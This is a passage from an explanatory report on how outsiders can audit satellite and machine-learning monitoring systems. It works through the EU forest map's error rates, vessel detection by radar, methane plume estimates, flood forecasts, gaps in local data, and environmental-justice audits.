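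The court answered that people may have someone else assess the material for them. Werkgroep Behoud de Peel brought an engineer to the hearing, and the court commissioned a report from an independent foundation and heard four of its experts. One expert's discovery can also help people who could not have paid for it. The court had about 200 similar cases pending when it ruled.

This does not make the parties equal. A farmer with an unusual problem may still have to pay for an expert, while the authority can call on RIVM. Court-appointed experts reduce this inequality, but they also need the documents.

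An objector who wants to check the total nitrogen reaching a bog may need emission data from every farm nearby. In 2025, the infrastructure ministry explained that it had delayed part of a decision on releasing such data because the data could identify individuals and it was waiting for clarity on the law (Ministerie van IenW, 2025). The Council of State ruled on similar requests that September.

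Farmers can check the first step for their own permits without help, because they know how many animals they keep and in which type of barn. A mistake in either would affect the result for every hexagon.

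## Watching forests, fisheries, methane and floods: which systems can be checked

A Dutch farmer can check the animal numbers behind a nitrogen permit, but coffee growers whose land looks like forest from space have less information to check. Mongabay's *Researchers find concerning gaps in global maps used for EUDR compliance* (2025) reports early results from a comparison of satellite-based maps with 600 coffee plots in Mexico, many of them decades old. The maps suggested that three-quarters of the plots broke the EU's deforestation law. They showed forest where farmers grow coffee under shade trees.

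The EU deforestation law bars cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and timber from the EU market if they come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. After two postponements, it is due to apply to most companies from 30 December 2026. It had not taken effect when Euronews published *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) at the end of October.

### From an image to a finding

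A satellite records light or radar echoes, and software turns these into findings such as "this plot was forest in 2020". Based on these findings, an inspector may stop a shipment, a buyer may drop a supplier, a lender may refuse a loan, and residents may leave their homes before a flood.

Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks ships, uses radar images to find vessels that do not appear in public tracking data. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, describe the main steps:

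1. A European satellite, Sentinel-1, sends radar pulses to the sea and records the echoes. This works at night and through cloud.
2. An algorithm looks for pixels much brighter than the water around them.
3. A neural network checks whether each bright spot is a real object and estimates its length.
4. Another network judges whether a vessel is fishing, from its length and its surroundings, such as the depth of the water and the distance to port.
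5. Software compares the vessel with positions that ships broadcast through the automatic identification system (AIS). If none matches, the vessel counts as "not publicly tracked".

The second step uses a simple rule. The algorithm flags a pixel of brightness x if

x > μ + nσ

where μ is the average brightness of the surrounding water, σ is its standard deviation, and n is a threshold the researchers choose. A lower n finds more small boats but also flags more waves.

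Paolo and colleagues found that 72–76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked between 2017 and 2021. An untracked vessel may still be fishing legally. Many vessels are not required to carry AIS, and in some busy waters satellites receive the signals poorly, so a ship can broadcast its position and still seem to be missing. To identify illegal fishing, an inspector would also need to know whether the vessel had a licence and was allowed to fish there.

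### Why 98.9% accuracy can mean mostly false alarms

Deforestation, illegal fishing and large gas leaks occur in few of the places a satellite images. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 plots, of which 100 have been cleared. It finds 90 of the cleared plots and wrongly flags 99 uncleared ones.

| | Cleared | Not cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
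| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector finds 90% of the clearings and is right about 90 + 9,801 = 9,891 plots, so it is 98.9% accurate. But only 90 of its 189 alerts, or 48%, are correct. A detector that never flagged anything would be slightly more accurate, at 99%, because it would be right about the 9,900 plots with no clearing.

Three kinds of document would reveal the problem. The first is the sampling design, which describes how the testers chose their plots. If they had tested equal numbers of cleared and intact plots, about 99% of the alerts would have been correct, the same distortion as in the CSAM classifier example.

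An auditor also needs the error rates for each class and region. The detector misses 10% of cleared plots and wrongly flags 1% of intact ones. In a region where only 10 plots in 10,000 are cleared, those rates would produce about nine correct alerts and 100 false ones.

The third document explains the source of the labels, which are the answers that testers treat as correct. If people label plots from the same blurry images the model uses, they may make the same mistakes as the model, and the test will count those mistakes as correct answers.

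### The Commission's forest map

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) publishes a free map of the world's forests as they were in 2020 to help companies and authorities apply the deforestation law. *GFC2020* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) describes the map's second version, which divides the land into 10-metre squares and labels each one forest or not forest.

The map combines 35 existing datasets, some of them made with machine learning, using fixed rules. The first rules collect every area that had trees around 2020 or seemed likely to regrow them. Later rules remove 578 million hectares of trees that are too short to count as forest or that stand on farmland or in towns. The law defines forest as more than half a hectare of land with trees over 5 metres tall and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground. It excludes farmland, even if it is covered in trees.

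That exclusion is difficult to apply from space because coffee bushes are hard to detect under a canopy. The rule meant to remove crops grown under shade trees removed only 2.45 million hectares, or 0.4% of the total. Bourgoin and colleagues acknowledge that the extent of such farming is still greatly underestimated.

To test the map, experts labelled 21,752 places using detailed satellite images, following a protocol published in JRC's *Accuracy Assessment of the Global Forest Cover Map for the Year 2020*. A second group independently relabelled 4,000 of these places, including all those the first group had been unsure about, and the two groups agreed on 92.8% of them. Some of the map's apparent errors may therefore be labelling errors.

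The map was 91.5% accurate overall, but 18% of the area it showed as forest was something else, and it missed 8.2% of the real forest. The errors varied widely by continent. In Africa, 24.6% of the mapped forest was not forest, about twice the share in Asia (12.5%). In Oceania, the map missed a quarter of the real forest.

Even results by continent can mislead a buyer, because the errors also depend on the crop. Bourgoin and colleagues compared the map with separate maps of places very likely to contain particular crops. The map showed forest on 6% of the cocoa area, 7% of the oil palm area and 31% of the rubber area. Most of the countries in the rubber comparison are in Asia, the continent with the lowest share of falsely mapped forest. A rubber buyer who relied on the figure for Asia would expect far fewer errors than the map has on rubber plantations.

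These errors matter because of how companies use the map. If a plot is a farm now and the map shows forest in 2020, the farmer appears to have cleared it after the cut-off date. About 20% of the test points with farm trees were wrongly mapped as forest. Suppose the same share held for 1,000 coffee farms, of which 20 had really replaced forest since 2020:

980 older farms × 20% = 196 false alarms

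Even if the map caught all 20 real cases, only 20 of the 216 flagged farms, or 9%, would have cleared forest.

Bourgoin and colleagues consider a false alarm less serious than a missed forest. A false alarm should lead a company to check better local data, which will probably clear the farm, whereas a missed forest may let deforestation go unnoticed. They stress that an overlap with mapped forest does not prove a breach of the law, and that the map is neither compulsory nor legally binding.

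This is reasonable if the company takes the second look, but it could instead buy its coffee elsewhere. Melvin Lippe, a researcher on the Mexican study, told Mongabay that relying too much on maps could lead large companies to avoid smallholders, an outcome he called "perverse". Fresh Cup's *Faulty Maps May Hurt Farmers as Importers Work to Comply* warns that buyers could avoid whole areas that a map misclassifies. Farmers there would then lose buyers because of an error they may never hear about.

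The law also leaves the choice of map open. Freitas Beyer, Köthke and Lippe (2025) examined 21 public datasets in *Assessing the Suitability of Available Global Forest Maps as Reference Tools*, and Mongabay reports that only two covered every part of the law's definition of forest. A company could judge a plot compliant using one map, and an authority could flag it using another. National maps may work better in some countries. ConfectioneryNews' *Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa maps more accurate than global datasets* (2025) reports on a cocoa industry assessment in which the two countries' own maps outperformed free global ones.

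Dutch ministers must publish the choices behind AERIUS so that people can dispute permits. An importer or farmer needs the same kind of information to dispute a map, so an authority that questions a shipment should name the map and the version it used.

### Three versions and a map without error rates

The conference abstract *Mapping Global Forest Cover of the Year 2020* gave a preliminary accuracy of 76% for the first version of the forest map and reported that the map missed forest more often than it marked forest where there was none. Version 2 had the opposite tendency. A farm could therefore have changed from "not forest" to "forest" between versions without any change in its tree cover.

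The accuracy figures of 76% and 91.5% come from different test samples, so the difference between them does not show how much the map improved. *Comparing National Forest maps and JRC Global Forest Cover map*, a set of slides by Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, is more useful for tracing why a result changed, because it lists what the JRC altered, including its treatment of tree crops and urban trees.

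Version 3 of the map is dated 28 November 2025. Its accuracy report, Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues' *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* (2026), followed on 8 May 2026, more than five months later. It found that accuracy had improved and that the total forest area closely matched the United Nations' estimate. But a close match in the global total can hide errors that cancel out, such as coffee farms mapped as forest in one country and real forest missed in another.

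A related map was free to use but lacked basic documentation. In December 2024, the JRC released a preliminary map of forest types, meant to help companies judge whether timber came from a degraded forest. In *Accuracy Assessment of the Preliminary Global Forest* (2025), NCASI complained that the Commission had provided no information on the map's accuracy. NCASI does research for the forest products industry, whose exports could suffer from errors in the map, so it had a reason to find fault. But the complaint was fair, because people who looked up a plot had no way to look up how often the map was wrong.

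### How well the vessel detector works

Paolo and colleagues report that the radar system's network for checking for real objects was right in 97.5% of its test cases, and its network for identifying fishing vessels was right in 90.5%. They also report detection rates by vessel length, which are the most useful figures for an inspector.

| Length of vessel | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Under 15 m | Most missed |
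| 15–20 m | About 60% |
| 25–50 m | About 80% |
| Over 50 m | More than 95% |

An inspector who sees an empty radar image can be fairly confident that no large ship was there, but the radar may have missed small fishing boats. Many industrial fishing vessels are only 10 to 20 metres long, so the real number is probably well above the number detected.

To calculate detection rates, the researchers took ships that had broadcast a position within two minutes of a radar image and checked whether the algorithm had found them. The test is sensible, but it covers only ships that broadcast. Metal reflects radar better than wood or fibreglass. If boats that don't broadcast are more often made of wood, the system will miss a larger share of them than the table indicates.

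False alarms were harder to measure because nobody has a list of places where there is no ship. The researchers looked at waters far from shore with little traffic and good AIS reception, treated every unmatched detection there as a possible false alarm, and found 5.4 per 10,000 square kilometres. If all were false alarms, about 2% of the system's detections worldwide would be false. Since some were probably real ships, the true figure should be lower.

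The labels for fishing vessels also came from ships that broadcast their identity, although the network is most needed to classify ships that do not. The researchers expect it to mistake some fishing boats for other vessels in places such as Southeast Asia, where much of the activity is untracked. In the fjords of Norway and Iceland, it may mistake leisure boats for fishing boats. A government that used the map to direct its patrols could therefore send too few to some of the waters where it has the least other evidence of fishing.

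The result also depends on an assumption about how common fishing vessels are. On average, the system detected about 30,000 untracked vessels at any moment. When the researchers assumed that two-thirds of the vessels in the test were fishing, the model classified 77% of these untracked vessels as fishing vessels. When they assumed one-third, it classified 63%, or about 4,200 fewer vessels. The researchers published both results, so readers can see how much the assumption matters.

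An auditor would also want a record of changes to the settings. The radar images changed over time, so the researchers raised the threshold n for one satellite from 14 in 2016 to 22 in January 2020 to keep detecting small vessels at the same rate. Without that record, an auditor could not tell whether a change in the count came from the fleet or from the software. In a later dataset, adding optical images tripled the number of detections, according to Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring*. Someone who joined the two datasets without reading the notes might think that traffic at sea had tripled.

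### What an auditor can get for each

The forest map and the vessel detector are both free and come with far more documentation than DWP's fraud model or most hiring tools, but they differ in what an outsider can check.

| What the auditor needs | Commission's forest map | Global Fishing Watch's radar detection |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 35 named input datasets; the map has no model of its own to train | Public; includes about 12,000 labelled radar samples and 120,000 samples for classifying fishing |
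| Labels | Public set of expert-labelled test points | From experts and from ships' broadcast identities |
| Code | Public | Public for matching ships with AIS; other code through its data portal |
| Weights | None of its own, though some inputs come from trained models | Not mentioned in the paper's data statement |
| Regional accuracy | By continent and ecological zone | Weak regions described in words; detection rates by length |
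| Change log | Reports for each version and a list of known issues | Update notices with the data |
| Way to contest a finding | A mailbox for questions; comments on drafts | None described in the paper |

Google Earth Engine's *EC JRC global map of forest cover 2020, V3* links to the forest map's reports, user guide and known issues, which saves an auditor much of the searching. Global Fishing Watch's *Vessel Detections Dataset from Sentinel-1 SAR* contains ship detections from 2017 until five days before the download, so a researcher can compare them with port records or patrol reports.

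The last row is the weakest for both. Governments have had some influence on the forest map. The Commission asked Australian officials in March 2024 to comment on the first draft so that it could revise the map by that December, according to letters released by the Australian Department of Agriculture. Individuals can write to a mailbox listed in the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the EU Observatory on Deforestation and Forest Degradation. But a correction in the next version of the map is of little use to a farmer whose harvest is ready now.

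A commercial service has gone further by offering an appeals process. ICE, which runs commodity exchanges, gives plots pass or fail badges based on maps from a company called Space Intelligence. ICE's *Comparing Forest Maps for EUDR at Farm Level* describes how, on appeal, experts examine detailed satellite images to decide whether a plot should pass. In one comparison of Brazilian coffee land, ICE reports an error rate of 3% for Space Intelligence's maps and 14% for version 2 of the Commission's map. ICE has an interest in that result because it sells the service. But the appeals process is worth copying, since it gives a grower a decision about a particular plot.

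### Methane leaks and river floods

Methane and floods pose a different difficulty because the evidence disappears. An inspector who arrives later can still see that a forest was cleared, but a methane plume may have blown away within hours.

The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System notifies governments and companies when satellites detect very large plumes. GHGSat, a Canadian company, operates its own satellites and sells measurements, including to oil and gas companies that want to find their own leaks. Both rely on the fact that methane absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light. Software looks for the pattern of a plume, and analysts can then estimate how fast the gas is escaping:

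emission rate = wind speed × mass of methane in the plume ÷ length of the plume

If a plume is 1,000 metres long and contains 500 kg of methane, and the effective wind speed is 3 metres per second, the emission rate is 1.5 kg per second, or 5.4 tonnes an hour. If the true wind speed were 2 metres per second, the rate would be 3.6 tonnes an hour. The satellite image would be the same in both cases, so a company disputing the figure would need the wind data as well as the image.

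An auditor should therefore ask for the time of the image, the wind estimate and its source, the margin of error, and the smallest leak the satellite can detect. That detection limit matters to people living near a gas field, because an image with no visible plume may only mean that the leaks were too small to see or had stopped temporarily. Outsiders can download an image from a public satellite and look for the plume again, but they can check a private satellite's image only as far as its owner allows.

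Google's Flood Hub is a free website that shows river flood forecasts. Its models learn from past weather and river gauge readings, and can make forecasts for rivers without gauges. People on those rivers may benefit most from the forecasts but have the least data to check them.

Severe floods are also too rare for a short local test. If a river has a 10% chance of a severe flood each year, a village that tests the forecasts for five years has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing none. Developers can combine results from thousands of rivers, but a good average could come mostly from rivers in rich countries with many gauges. A village needs results for rivers like its own, including the share of floods the system missed, the share of warnings that were false, and how many days ahead the warnings came. It also needs past forecasts as Google issued them, because a newer model's reconstruction of an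 old flood does not show what residents were told at the time.

### Why the missing places stay hidden

The lack of local data makes a test uncertain and can also hide an error completely. *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hail. US hail reports cluster in cities and along roads because people are there to see it, so a model trained on these reports may learn to predict hail where people live.

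Suppose 100 hailstorms hit a city and 100 hit the countryside around it, and people report 90 of the city storms and 30 of the rural ones. A model that predicted exactly the 120 reported storms would miss 10 storms in the city and 70 in the countryside. If testers used the same reports, the model would get a perfect score in both places, so results by region would not reveal the missed storms. The auditor would have to know how the reports were collected.

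Instrument coverage can have similar gaps. In 2021, the US Environmental Protection Agency had just over 1,100 air-quality sensors, spread fairly evenly across the country. There were also more than 5,500 cheaper PurpleAir sensors, but these were concentrated in areas that were whiter and richer than average. Adding the PurpleAir data would make the dataset about six times as large but less representative. McGovern and colleagues also point to gaps in the national weather radar network that leave some Black communities in the southeast poorly covered.

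Weather records can be wrong or incomplete. People tend to overestimate wind speeds and round them to multiples of five. Someone once filled a public weather-reporting app with false wind reports that traced the border of Alabama. Storms can also destroy the instruments that measure them, so the most extreme cases may be missing from the data.

McGovern and colleagues noted that environmental scientists had no standard way of recording such shortcomings in their data. A datasheet could do this if it included a map showing both where observations came from and where nobody had looked. They also recommended considering the population when choosing sites for new sensors. The same approach could help with crops. Fresh Cup describes an open collection of about 100,000 location points in Ghana and Vietnam that mapmakers can use for coffee and cocoa. Growers in countries without such a collection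 will have to wait for similar improvements.

### Environmental-justice audits

Better local data would help an auditor measure errors, but someone still has to decide which errors matter and who should have a say. In *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, Rakova and Dobbe (2023) propose a type of audit based on the environmental justice movement, which campaigns against the unequal burden of pollution and other environmental harm. They argue that auditors should examine an algorithm together with the people, institutions and natural surroundings it affects.

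Rakova and Dobbe make three recommendations. Auditors should consider a wider range of evidence and report disagreements and uncertainties instead of a single verdict. People should have a real way to report harm and obtain a remedy. Audits should take place where the system is used, with the people who live there. Rakova and Dobbe also provide a table of questions, such as whose knowledge counts as data, who can see which information, and how bias might affect living things other than humans. Some questions concern the energy and materials that computing uses.

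The Mexican coffee plots are a good test of environmental-justice auditing. An ordinary audit would report how often the map mistakes coffee for forest. An environmental-justice audit would also ask growers how old their plots are, find out which buyers had rejected them, and look for a way to reverse the decision. It might also question whether a shaded coffee farm that shelters wildlife should be treated like a bare field. The question about other living things is useful too, because the forest map is less accurate in dry, open forests than in tropical rainforest, and errors there can affect wildlife even if no farmer complains.

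Such an audit would need much more than the published documents. The auditor would need the locations of the plots, which buyers hold and growers may not want to make public. Someone would have to visit the farms, and a team visiting five plots a day would need 120 working days to cover 600. Someone would also have to pay the growers for their time, and a buyer or an authority would have to agree in advance to act on the findings.

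Like importers, growers have a financial interest in the answer, so the auditor could not rely on their word alone. Meine van Noordwijk of World Agroforestry, a research organisation, and colleagues suggest checking plots on the ground for signs that they existed before 2021 and consulting official land records, according to Mongabay. These checks would help show whether a grower's account was true. *Avoiding access inequity due to classification errors* (2025) proposes that smallholders and cooperatives help build regional crop datasets and be compensated for it. This would involve them before the map was finished, when mistakes are easier to correct.

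The proposal's main weakness is that it has no standard for passing or failing. Two auditors could answer the same question about a community's sense of identity differently, and neither would be clearly wrong. Rakova and Dobbe leave connecting their ideas with existing policy and applying them in particular fields to future work. They also cite a survey of 189 people involved in algorithm audits, who reported that their biggest problems were that organisations did not want to be audited and that nobody could enforce the results. A longer and more expensive audit would make organisations more reluctant unless a law required it. For now, the questions are most useful for deciding what an audit should cover, while measured error rates and dated land records can settle individual cases.

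### Reasons for secrecy

Companies that sell satellite images have good reason not to give them away, but they can still publish test results. The experts who tested the Commission's forest map looked at commercial images through services such as Google Earth and Bing, and the JRC could still publish the experts' labels. A company that sells maps could publish its sampling design and its error rates by crop and region without releasing any images.

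Louis Reymondin, a scientist at the agricultural research organisation Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, told ConfectioneryNews that buyers should require commercial providers to have a third party test their maps. Like the assessors of AI models, the tester could keep some test points private so that mapmakers could not tailor their maps to them.

Protecting wildlife is a stronger reason for withholding data. Researchers use AI to count endangered animals in detailed satellite images, and poachers could use the animals' coordinates. Auditors need the coordinates to check individual detections, so a conservation agency should share them confidentially. The agency can still publish how many animals the system misses in each type of habitat.

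The risk of evasion depends on what the system is looking for. Paolo and colleagues disclosed that their system misses most boats under 15 metres and ignores the first kilometre from shore. A fishing company could exploit this by using smaller boats or staying close to the coast, but an expert could have guessed much of it from the publicly known resolution of the satellite's images. A gas plant operator could gain more from knowing exactly when a satellite will pass, because it could release gas at another time. A farmer who clears a forest gains little from the timetable, since the trees will still be missing on the next pass.
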